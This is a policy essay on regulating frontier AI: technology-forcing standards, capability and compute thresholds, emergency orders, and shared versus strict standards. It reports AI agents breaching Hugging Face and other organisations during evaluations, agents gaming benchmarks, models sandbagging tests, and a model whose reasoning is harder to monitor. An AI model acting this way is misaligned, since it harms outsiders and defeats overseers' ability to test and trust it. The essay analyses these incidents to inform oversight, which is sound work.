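A good examiner checks whether the evidence supports the claim. OpenAI, for example, defends Astra's release by arguing that the model respects restrictions better than Sol, even though it is harder to monitor. Part of its evidence comes from a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, in which a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But OpenAI identified misbehaviour by judging the models' written reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less, so the monitor may have missed more of its misbehaviour. The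 planted-target test does not have this weakness, because testers could see whether the model attacked.

Finally, a law could adopt an outside benchmark and add a ratchet, a rule against lowering the required score. But a ratchet can preserve a bad measure. If researchers discovered that a required test rewarded models for hiding their reasoning, a strict ratchet would still prevent the regulator from lowering the score required on it.

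### ARI's rising floor

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026, tries to avoid that problem by applying the ratchet to the level of protection. The blueprint proposes a federal law for developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The law would cover models they use internally as well as those they release.

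Each developer would publish a framework on five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and autonomous models that escape control. For each risk, the framework would describe the developer's tests, explain why they are sufficient, and state which results would trigger safeguards and when the developer would notify the government. It would also state the conditions for stopping development or release.

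A federal regulator would set minimum standards for these frameworks and review them on a fixed cycle. It would draw on developers' commitments, independent research, inspection results, and advice from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. It could add kinds of risk to the original five but not remove any of those five.

The most important sentence for technology forcing is "Proven feasibility informs the floor but does not cap it." The regulator would consider what developers had already achieved but could ask for more. ARI expressly rejects a standard based on the industry average or one that defaults to best practice.

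This allows the regulator to force new technology but does not clearly require it to. In ARI's example, a developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, which prompts the government to strengthen its requirements in a later cycle. A cautious regulator could always wait for such a demonstration, and the blueprint would then work like a best-performer rule. To go further, Congress could require a particular result or the greatest achievable reduction in risk.

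Under ARI's ratchet, the regulator could relax a technical requirement if safety research made it unnecessary, as long as the public's margin of safety did not shrink. For example, a developer might replace an expensive filter with a training method that worked better. The regulator would first have to compare how much protection the two methods gave. It could probably do this for jailbreaks by measuring how many hours of expert attack each method withstood, but the comparison would be much harder for loss of control.

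Government examiners would check whether each developer followed its framework and whether the framework met the federal standards. Once officials certified that enough private verifiers were ready, they could help check whether developers followed their frameworks, but only the government could judge whether a framework met the standards. At first, the developer would choose one verifier to work alongside the government. Later, the government would assign a second verifier to replace its own examiners, though the government would still carry out a share of the examinations. Developers' fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator.

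If the two sides disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to halt further development or deployment until they settled the dispute. Senior officials could also order an emergency halt, which would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant the extension.

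Developers would also report confidentially every quarter on how far they had automated AI research and how closely people still supervised it. They would report major changes within four business days. States could set stricter rules, and complying with the federal law would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. The federal law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, so its minimum standards could lapse even if they had been raised by then.

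### Three developers over two years

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar each sell a chatbot that could help someone make a biological weapon. A government team needs 400 hours to get substantial help from Alder's chatbot, 150 hours for Birch's and 50 for Cedar's. Two universities have shown that a new method raises the time needed to 600 hours on a similar model, but no developer uses it. By next year, Alder's own research will raise its chatbot's time to 500 hours, while Birch and Cedar will do only what the law requires. These numbers are invented. Each rule takes effect immediately unless the table gives a date.

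| Option | Demand this year | Demand next year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed target of 1,000 hours from next January; one-year waiver for developers that reach 300 | Prepare for the deadline | All three need the waiver; Birch and Cedar must reach 300 to qualify |
| Match the best developer | Birch and Cedar must reach 400 | Birch and Cedar must reach 500 |
| Match the average of the best five | Birch and Cedar must reach 200 | Birch and Cedar must reach 300 |
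| Top Runner | None; officials set a target of 500 for three years' time | None yet |
| State of the art | All three must adopt the new method and reach about 600 | Nothing more unless research advances |
| Benefits must exceed risk | Cedar must reach 100 | None; the required level falls to 50 |
| Safety case | Each must prove that its safeguards are sufficient | Each must update its proof for new models and attacks |
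| Outside benchmark of 100 hours, with a ratchet | Cedar must reach 100 | Cedar must reach 150 if the standards body raises the level to 150; the level stays at 100 if the body lowers it |
| ARI's floor | All must meet the level the regulator judges adequate, such as 200 | The floor cannot fall; Alder's 500 may lead the regulator to raise it |

The average is low because there are only three developers, so Cedar's poor score counts towards the "best five". Alder, the leader, has to do the most this year under the state-of-the-art duty, because only that rule makes it adopt something new at once.

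To illustrate the benefit-against-risk row, suppose each chatbot brings $20 billion in benefits, and an assessor estimates the expected loss from misuse at $2,000 billion divided by the hours of resistance. Alder's expected loss is $5 billion, Birch's about $13 billion and Cedar's $40 billion, so only Cedar fails. Cedar must reach 100 hours to bring its expected loss down to $20 billion. If the chatbots are twice as useful next year but no more dangerous, 50 hours is enough, so Cedar could drop from 100 hours back to 50 and still pass. But a more useful model may also be more dangerous, which would raise the required level again.

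The safety case could reverse the ranking. Alder might fail if it sells to anybody and cannot show that its safeguards would stop a well-funded group willing to spend 1,000 hours trying to get around them. Cedar might pass if it sells only to a few dozen vetted laboratories and checks every request. A safety case has the advantage of accounting for how a company uses its model, which a single score does not, but two examiners could easily disagree about the same case.

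A legislature could combine several options. For jailbreaks, it might require every new model to match the best developer's models now and meet a fixed target later. For loss of control, where the measures are much weaker, it might require a safety case.

### Objections

A law can require a result that nobody yet knows how to achieve and leave the method to developers, as the car and vinyl chloride rules did. But the regulator needs some reason to think the result is achievable. For jailbreaks, the fortyfold improvement in six months is a good reason. Any deadline for a major improvement in readable reasoning would be largely a guess, because OpenAI is still investigating why Astra gained so much control over what it writes.

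Developers may also train their models to pass the test without making them safer. Chen and colleagues found that methods generalised when tuned to several different evaluations, but not when tuned to only one. A monitor also caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model to get a higher score by chance, and some had built training data that imitated the evaluation.

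A regulator can make this harder by using several tests, keeping the questions secret and changing them regularly. It must still publish what it measures and what counts as a pass, or it will repeat the mistake made with the crash-test dummy. Secret questions do not help if a model can detect that it is being tested, so the regulator should compare test results with incidents after release.

A best-performer rule may lead the best performers to hide their progress. If Alder reports 500 hours, its own next model will have to match that score. Alder may prefer to leave its new safeguard unused, much as Californian carmakers did with emission devices. But a higher standard would cost Birch and Cedar more than it would cost Alder, so Alder might be glad to report its score. A fixed target removes this reason to hide progress because Alder's results do not change the target. ARI's examiners might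 also find the unused safeguard, and a law could give the first developer to disclose a better method extra time on other duties.

Developers also know far more about their models than a regulator does. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and could see its reasoning for only two of them. A regulator with so little access could not enforce a demanding standard. ARI would give the government permanent teams of examiners, modelled on those the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks. A safety case helps too, because missing evidence counts against the developer. The law should also avoid discouraging candour. OpenAI published bad results on Astra's reasoning, and it might publish less if every such admission led to a fine.

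A standard that nobody can yet meet amounts to a ban. Some campaigners would welcome one, because they want to stop frontier development until somebody can show that it is safe. For them, such a standard has an advantage over a simple moratorium because it defines what would end the ban and rewards the first company to meet it. Opponents can fairly reply that a legislature that would not vote for a ban should not impose one by accident through a technical test. The statute should specify whether the regulator may set a level that no current model meets, and what happens if every developer misses the deadline. Otherwise, developers may expect the government to postpone the standard, as Congress did for carmakers, and put off the research that the standard was supposed to force.

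## How should standards treat capabilities not yet in use?

A rule that a chatbot must withstand 500 hours of expert attack works only if testers can examine the chatbot and know which abilities to look for. But a developer may keep a model in-house, testers may overlook something it can do, or no model may have the worrying ability yet. A standard can demand much more in some of these cases than in others.

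### Unreleased, overlooked and future capabilities

Suppose a developer has trained a model that can break into well-defended computer networks, and uses it only inside the company. Because the capability already exists, a standard can require everything it would require for a model on sale, including testing the model, protecting its weights, limiting which staff and systems may use it, and reporting accidents. The main legal question is whether these duties start at release or earlier.

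The developer's tests may miss such an ability because the testers prompted the model badly or because the model underperformed on purpose. A law cannot make a company guard against a specific ability that nobody knows about, but it can help people discover the ability sooner by requiring outside testers, further tests after release, and monitoring for misuse.

A standard can also require a safety margin. If a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and the test can understate its ability by up to 15 points, the safeguards should start at a measured score of 65. Some harmless models will then need safeguards too.

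The third case is an ability that no model has yet, such as running a whole AI research programme without human help. A standard can require the developer to state which test results would show that a model was gaining the ability, which safeguards it would then use, and what it would do if they weren't ready. It can also require trials of those safeguards on today's models. But nobody can fully test a safeguard against a model that doesn't exist, so a detailed technical rule would be largely a guess.

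From outside a company, the first case can look the same as the third. A regulator that sees only released models may believe an ability is years away when a developer is already using it.

### Breaches during tests in 2026

The Hugging Face breach happened before OpenAI released the model involved. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. After an independent investigation, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

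On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that malicious software from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August.

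These incidents are good evidence that a model can harm outsiders before its developer sells it. Duties that begin at release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, and a filter on customers' requests would not have helped. They are much weaker evidence that an unreleased model will cause a catastrophe, because the reported damage was far below the legal definitions of one.

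They also do not justify less testing, because developers need difficult tests to find dangerous abilities. A law could instead set conditions for running such tests, including isolation from the internet, live monitoring and a quick way to stop. Much of this would rely on existing technology. Anthropic traced its breaches to misconfigured evaluations, a problem that calls for more care with known methods. But keeping hundreds of capable agents isolated from one another may require new methods.

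### Training compute as a trigger

Most frontier AI laws decide which models they cover by the amount of computing power used in training, usually called compute. Compute has a major advantage over other triggers because developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities.

But compute measures what went into a model, while the law is meant to address what the model can do. A huge model may be harmless, and a smaller one may be dangerous because its developer used better methods or trained it on a stronger model's answers. A training threshold also doesn't count the computing power a model uses when it runs, though many models do better on hard problems when they run for longer.

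The FRONTIER Act would make one of these errors hard to correct. The Under Secretary could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, even though the U.S. House of Representatives text requires the Under Secretary to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

If a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations today and better algorithms halve the requirement every year, a developer would need only 2.5 × 10^25 operations after two years, and its model would fall outside the law. The Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold. The drafters may have wanted to reassure small companies that an official could not extend the law to them, but the bill's separate revenue and spending thresholds already spare small companies its heaviest duties.

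California has a similar problem. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that an early draft of SB 53 let the attorney general update the law's definitions. Under the final version, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and the legislature has to adopt them, though it can move the threshold in either direction.

ARI also sets its initial threshold at 10^26 operations but calls compute an imperfect proxy. Its regulator would adjust the threshold on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. ARI's definition includes a model still in training if the developer intends to reach the threshold. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that a model still in training does not yet count.

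### Capability thresholds and if-then duties

A capability threshold depends on what a model does in tests. It is usually the condition in an if-then duty, which requires a developer to add certain safeguards if its model crosses the threshold. Such a duty can cover an ability that no model has yet without imposing the full cost today. If the ability never arrives, the developer pays only for the tests and the plan.

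The duty fails if the tests miss the ability, if the developer tests too rarely, or if the warning comes too late to build the safeguard. A law should therefore specify when developers must test. Testing only before release is too late for a model that the company has already used internally for months. Testing at set points during training, before internal use and before release would catch more, though each round would take time and staff.

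The law should also specify what happens after a test produces a worrying result but before a safeguard is ready. ARI's rule that work must stop during a dispute over a safeguard gives developers a strong reason to prepare early. It also gives them a reason to avoid finding worrying results, so someone else should run or check some of the tests.

Standards need a way to address capabilities that testers missed. Under the FRONTIER Act, if new information, including "emergent model capabilities", overturned an IVO's finding that a developer's safeguards were acceptable, the IVO would have seven days to report it. The developer would then have seven days to describe its response. This is one of the bill's better provisions, although the IVO still couldn't make the developer act.

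### Internal use

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developer's public report on each model is due only before deployment. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to have a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut a model down before they began training it.

The FRONTIER Act follows California's division but covers internal use in more places. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer could therefore let outside experts test a model without first publishing a report, which is sensible because requiring one would discourage outside testing. The developer could also use the model internally for a year without publishing a report on it.

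Other duties would still apply during that year. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides whether to use a model internally. Like SB 53, the bill requires large developers to send the government a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. IVOs must assess internal use at the very largest companies, and every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, including those from internal use.

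California counts a loss of control as an incident only if it results in injury or major property damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The FRONTIER Act counts any loss of control of a frontier model and gives the developer 72 hours to report it. If the bill had applied in July, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach by 23 July, three days after it linked the attack to its agents. Under California's definition, OpenAI might have argued that it didn't have to report the breach because nobody was hurt.

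Neither text sets a level of safety for internal use. A developer could give an unreleased model wide access to the developer's own systems, record its reasons and still comply with both texts. Under the federal bill, an IVO could call that decision inadequate, but the government could overrule the decision only through an emergency order.

### Emergency orders

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary could start with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger left no time.

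A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's outputs.

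The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Since a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" of mass harm, a literal reading requires only that the risk be present, and the disaster could be years away. On that reading, the Secretary could stop a training run because the finished model would foreseeably be dangerous, even if the model had no dangerous abilities at the time.

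A developer would argue that Congress must have meant the word "imminent" to add something, since otherwise every catastrophic risk would justify an emergency order. That is the more natural reading of a section about emergencies, and courts might be reluctant to find such a broad power in a definition. But the dispute could take months to resolve, so Congress should say whether the risk or the disaster itself must be imminent.

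The two readings matter for Fathom's complaint that the government needs tools to act "upstream". If the disaster must be close, the Secretary can do little about a serious weakness that nobody is about to exploit. If only the risk must be present, the Secretary can intervene early, but with a very severe power and little outside control. No court could review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional claims. ARI's version would require the government to go to court within 72 hours.

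An emergency order also depends on somebody noticing the emergency. In July, OpenAI took about a week from the start of the attack to link it to its own agents. An order issued then could have stopped further tests, but it could not have prevented the original breach.

### The voluntary federal review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and setting the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

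Developers can ask whether a model they are still developing qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they can help choose. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

This trigger depends on capability rather than compute, so it could apply to a small but dangerous model. It also allows a review before even a limited release. But it covers only cyber capabilities, which leaves out biological weapons and most forms of loss of control. It doesn't require any safeguard, and a developer can decline to take part.

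The process is hard for outsiders to judge. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmarking with the EU's public criteria. Secrecy makes the tests harder to train for and avoids showing attackers which abilities matter most, but it also prevents the public from checking whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it evenly. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the administration had finished the voluntary framework by early August. The White House had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

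The review may also be less voluntary than it looks. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes how the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme. If so, it has no published criteria and gives developers no right of appeal. The FRONTIER Act would limit such informal pressure by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to justify a restriction on other grounds.

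Government testers already had some access before the order. By May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models, and five leading American developers had agreed to take part. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the center has no permanent legal basis. The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September promised controls during both training and deployment, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026) reports that the companies have since promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. These promises apply earlier in development than the 30-day review, but they are also voluntary.

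Liu (2026) argues in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* that voluntary rules can be a useful first stage if the government plans how to make them binding. NIST published a voluntary cybersecurity framework in 2014, and the White House required federal agencies to use it in 2017, but it remains voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure. The example supports using government contracts to pressure AI developers, but it also shows that the change can be slow and partial.

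| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations | A classified level of cyber capability |
| Who can change the trigger | The legislature | The Under Secretary can raise it; only Congress can lower it | The agencies that run the process |
| Internal use | The framework must assess the risk | The framework must cover the decision; IVOs assess the largest developers | Developers may consult the government during development |
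| Before release | Publish a report | Publish a report | Offer access for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders | None |

### Reviews and the speed of progress

A standard can be sound on the day it takes effect and out of date at its next review. One rough way to see how quickly this could happen is METR's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. If a horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows over *t* months by a factor of

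2^(*t*/*d*).

With *d* at four, a year contains three doublings, or eightfold growth, and three years contain nine, or 512-fold growth.

| Interval | Example | Doublings | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Summaries of internal-use risk under the FRONTIER Act | 0.75 | 1.7-fold |
| 6 months | Longest gap between an IVO's reports | 1.5 | 2.8-fold |
| 1 year | Review of the minimum requirements for frameworks | 3 | 8-fold |
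| 2 years | Review of the compute threshold | 6 | 64-fold |
| 3 years | Usual time to write an ISO standard | 9 | 512-fold |

If a model could complete 16-hour tasks when an ISO committee started work on a standard, its successors would be able to complete 128-hour tasks, or about three working weeks, after one year. By the time the standard appeared, they would be able to complete 8,192-hour tasks, or about four working years.

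Small changes in the doubling time make a large difference to the projection. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would mean about 17-fold growth in a year. The 2019–2025 trend of about seven months would mean only about threefold growth. METR also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the three-year figure extends the trend far beyond anything researchers have measured.

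The calculation only suggests how different the models at the next review may be from those the regulator had in mind. None of these numbers measures danger, and a model that can work on tasks eight times as long is not eight times as likely to cause a catastrophe. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and a model that succeeds half the time may be useless to an attacker who gets one chance. The length of a task also doesn't determine how dangerous it is, since some dangerous help takes only minutes. Safeguards improve as well, as the fortyfold gain in resistance to jailbreaks showed.

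That still helps with the timing of if-then duties. Suppose a danger begins when models can complete tasks of length *D*, and developers need *L* months to build the safeguard. The duty to start building should begin at

*D* / 2^(*L*/*d*).

If the danger begins at 64 hours, the horizon doubles every four months and a safeguard takes eight months to develop, work on the safeguard should start when models reach 16 hours. If it takes a year, work should start at 8 hours. Real dangers rarely have such a clear starting point, so a regulator would need other evidence and a margin for error. But a threshold set where the danger begins is almost certainly too late if the safeguard does not yet exist.

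### Evidence, preparation or proof

ARI's blueprint bases its standards on capabilities and conduct, and rejects "hypothetical or supposed capabilities". This protects developers from rules based on speculation and gives developers and regulators something to test. However, developers must still set the triggers for safeguards in advance, so ARI requires a plan before there is evidence of a capability and the safeguard itself only afterward.

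The weakness of this approach is that evidence of an ability depends on who has looked for it. If a developer's tests miss an ability, it remains "supposed" until an accident or a better test reveals it. ARI's government examiners would reduce this problem, but a regulator that relied on developers' own tests would often be the last to learn of such abilities.

The second position is to require preparation for any danger experts can reasonably foresee. The FRONTIER Act leans this way, since its definition of catastrophic risk includes "foreseeable" risks as well as demonstrated ones. Newsom arguably did too in his SB 1047 veto statement, which called for rules based on an empirical analysis of the "trajectory" of AI capabilities, since a trajectory includes where the technology is heading. Critics can object that almost anything is foreseeable to somebody, and that a company can satisfy a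 planning duty with a document nobody uses. A regulator could partly address these objections by naming the dangers and requiring drills, such as a timed shutdown of a group of agents.

A third group wants developers to prove that a model is safe before they proceed. Similarly, a drug company can make a new drug and test it under controls, but can't sell it until it has shown regulators that the drug is safe and effective. For AI, the hard part is deciding which steps must wait for proof. Developers could in principle prove a model safe before release, because the model exists and experts can attack it. Proving safety before training is much harder, because there is no model to test. Internal use falls between the two, and the 2026 breaches make a good case for first requiring at least some evidence that the test environment is secure.

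Nobody can prove that a model has no undiscovered dangerous ability. A rule that strictly required such proof would therefore ban new models, while a looser rule would require a safety case with a reasonable margin. The looser rule is more useful for abilities that a model has already shown. For abilities that no model has, preparation is probably the most that a standard can usefully require, unless the legislature has decided to stop development.

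### Acting too early and too late

A premature rule can require the wrong safeguard or an impossible one. Critics of SB 1047 said its requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely was technically infeasible and would hinder open-source development. Early rules can also delay benefits. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners so they could strengthen their defences, and a rule against any release of such a model would have delayed defenders as well as attackers. If the predicted danger never appears, companies and voters may also take the next warning less seriously.

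The effects of acting late can be irreversible. A company cannot recover model weights once thieves have copied them or it has published them for download, though it can withdraw a chatbot from sale. If a regulator waits for a demonstrated catastrophe, developers also lose the time they needed to build a safeguard.

The more a precaution costs, the more likely a capability must be to arrive before the precaution is worth taking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unprepared world would lose $100 billion if a certain capability arrived before the next review, and that a precaution would prevent 30% of that loss. The precaution is worth taking if the probability of arrival is greater than its cost divided by $30 billion. Tests and drills that cost $200 million are worth it above a probability of about 0.7%, while a release delay that costs $20 billion and prevents the same share of the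 loss is worth it only above about 67%. A loss that included human extinction would favour caution far more strongly.

The comparison supports requiring cheap precautions, such as secure test environments, before anyone has demonstrated the danger. It supports requiring expensive ones only once a threshold is reached, as long as the threshold leaves enough time to act. It also shows that regulators most need to know how soon the ability is likely to arrive.

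Companies hold much of that evidence. ARI's proposed quarterly reports on automated AI research would reveal some of it, which matters because such automation could make progress too fast for any fixed review cycle. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the proposal as a way to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in building new models. The federal task force that President Trump created in October is also considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk. Neither kind of report would make a model safer by itself, but a regulator could use them to set thresholds based on the models developers have, rather than only those they have released.

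## When is a shared standard better than a stricter one?

Even a country with well-chosen thresholds can leave its people exposed to a model built abroad. A weaker standard that many countries accept may therefore remove more risk in total than a strict national one. That depends on how much development each standard covers, how much it reduces the risk from that development, and how developers and other governments respond. A few countries host most frontier AI development, so it is harder to justify a weaker shared standard for AI than for aircraft.

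### What happened after the EPA matched ICAO

The EPA copied ICAO's limits mainly because it could not regulate most aircraft emissions. According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, it also did so because it had worked hard to win agreement on the first international carbon dioxide standard, and because it thought identical rules would reduce paperwork for manufacturers and avoid putting American ones at a disadvantage.

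Countries must recognise one another's aircraft certificates, so a stricter American limit would have applied to aircraft that American officials certify but probably would not have kept out less efficient foreign planes.

The EPA was betting that cooperation would lead to stricter international limits later, and ICAO has since tightened them. Its environmental committee recommended the change in February 2025, and its governing council adopted it on 27 March 2026. New designs must meet a limit 10% stricter from 2031, according to ICAO's *New aircraft will face stricter environmental standards*. The committee had recommended only 3% for small aircraft, according to Owen (2025) in *Emissions Technical*. Existing designs face milder changes from 2035. Of these, planes under 46 tonnes keep their current limit, while those between 70 and 115 tonnes must meet the old limit for new designs.

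This outcome partly supports the EPA. Countries kept cooperating, and the new limits apply across ICAO's 193 member states, which no American rule could have achieved. But the second standard came nine years after the first, and new designs have until 2031 to comply. Nobody knows whether a stricter American rule would have delayed the agreement or sped it up by showing what manufacturers could do.

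ICAO's latest decision also gives some support to the states that sued the EPA. If the EPA had adopted California's proposal in January 2021, a limit 10 to 20% stricter than ICAO's limit at the time would have taken effect between 2029 and 2031. ICAO has now chosen a 10% stricter limit on about the same schedule, which suggests that the states' demand was feasible. The EPA could reply that ICAO's new limit covers far more aircraft.

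A shared standard can also be too strict. Owen reports that ICAO's committee compared seven levels of strictness for new designs. About 76% of aircraft could meet the mildest level without changes, but only 38% could meet the fourth. In one model, the committee assumed that manufacturers would respond slowly, and that any part of the market where they could not make a compliant plane would carry on unchanged. In that model, the strictest level cut emissions less than some milder ones. The result depends on these assumptions, but a rule that regulators will not enforce against a whole industry could fail in the same way.

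### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

No treaty sets a minimum level of safety for frontier models, and no country has to accept another's certificate that a model is safe. A country with a strict AI law could therefore apply it to foreign models as a condition of sale, subject to trade rules. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act is any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or started training, a frontier model. A foreign company that sold such a model to Americans would probably have the same duties as an American one.

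A strict AI law also has less existing cooperation to damage, because governments have barely started to negotiate common limits. It might still make a future agreement harder to reach, for example if other countries saw it as an attempt to protect American companies.

Most leading frontier developers are in the United States and China, so the American government can directly regulate a large share of frontier development, whereas the EPA could regulate only about a quarter of aircraft emissions. This concentration also makes an international standard easier to negotiate, because an agreement between two governments would cover most leading developers.

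The argument for wide coverage is in one respect stronger for AI than for aircraft emissions. Emissions add up, so cutting a tonne does as much good in one country as in another. But an AI catastrophe could come from a single model, so a rule that covers 90% of development but misses the most reckless developer may leave most of the danger in place.

### A simple model of coverage and stringency

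Let *c* be the share of world frontier development that a rule covers, and *r* the share of the risk that it removes from that development. The rule's benefit is then

*c* × *r*.

Apart from the aircraft coverage of about a quarter, all the numbers below are invented.

| Rule | Calculation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Strict national rule | 60% × 50% | 0.30 |
| Weak shared rule | 90% × 20% | 0.18 |
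| Weak shared rule, with the strict rule on top in one country | (60% × 50%) + (30% × 20%) | 0.36 |
| Strict national rule with the EPA's coverage of aircraft emissions | 25% × 50% | 0.125 |

The strict national rule is better than the weak shared one if it covers 60% of development, but worse if it covers 25%. The break-even point is 36%, because 36% × 50% gives 0.18, the same as the shared rule. The EPA could therefore have been right about aircraft even if the same reasoning would be wrong for AI.

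Now suppose that a strict rule drives some developers away. If a share *m* of the covered development moves to places with no rule, the benefit falls to

0.30 × (1 − *m*).

This equals 0.18 when *m* is 0.4. The strict rule therefore remains better unless more than 40% of the development it covers (24% of the world total) moves elsewhere. If developers also drop safeguards when they move, becoming 25% more dangerous than before, the break-even point falls from 40% to about 27%.

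The best result comes from using the shared rule as a minimum and adding the strict rule on top. Even if every developer then moved to a country with the shared rule, the benefit would be at least 0.18.

The EPA worried that a stricter national rule might prevent the shared one from improving. On these numbers, the shared rule would have to remove more than a third of the risk to beat the strict national rule alone, and more than 40% to beat the combination. A government that holds back to preserve cooperation should therefore have good reason to expect a large improvement. It should also count the protection it gives up while it waits, which could matter much more for AI than it did during ICAO's nine years.

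In the model, every unit of development is equally dangerous. If the uncovered developers are unusually careless, coverage should count for more. If the most capable models pose most of the danger and their developers are all in one country, a strict rule there should count for more.

### Would developers leave?

A company cannot escape a rule on sales by moving its laboratory unless it also gives up its customers. A company that left the United States for China might also struggle to get the best chips. Lau and colleagues report that members of Congress from both parties want tighter controls on chip exports to China.

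A rule on training or internal use is easier to avoid. A company could train a model abroad, use it there for research and sell only a later model in the United States. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring anybody who sells a model to show how they developed it.

Companies can also keep a product out of a strict market without relocating. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, gave no rights to companies based in the EU. Keeping a model out protects people in that market from some local misuse, but it does little to prevent harm that crosses borders.

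### Do strict rules spread?

A strict rule may spread if other governments copy it or companies apply it everywhere. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995). Federal law let California set stricter car emission standards than the rest of the country. Manufacturers that wanted to sell there had to meet them, and in 1990 Congress moved national standards towards California's.

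The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a similar process in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Companies often follow EU rules worldwide when the European market is too valuable to leave and making one product costs less than making several. They may then ask their own governments to adopt the same rules, so that local rivals have to meet them too.

Frontier AI only partly fits this account. Training a model is expensive, so a company will probably not train a separate one for each country. If an EU rule requires the company to train its model to refuse dangerous requests, customers elsewhere are likely to get the same model. But a company can easily use different filters, release dates and account checks in different countries.

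Similar provisions have spread across American frontier AI laws and bills. New York modelled its amended RAISE Act on California's SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Utah bill with the same computing threshold and the same $500 million revenue threshold for its heaviest duties. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, reports that the law firm DLA Piper saw the influence of California, New York and Illinois in the federal draft of June 2026.

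However, it was mostly the duty to publish and follow a safety framework that spread. New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases when it moved towards California's approach. Harmonisation therefore weakened New York's law, which is the opposite of what Vogel described.

Other strict proposals failed or lost their strictest parts. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's bill, which then died in the Senate. In 2024 Colorado passed a law on AI used in important decisions such as hiring. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with one based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new law dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC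 Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The EU also postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems.

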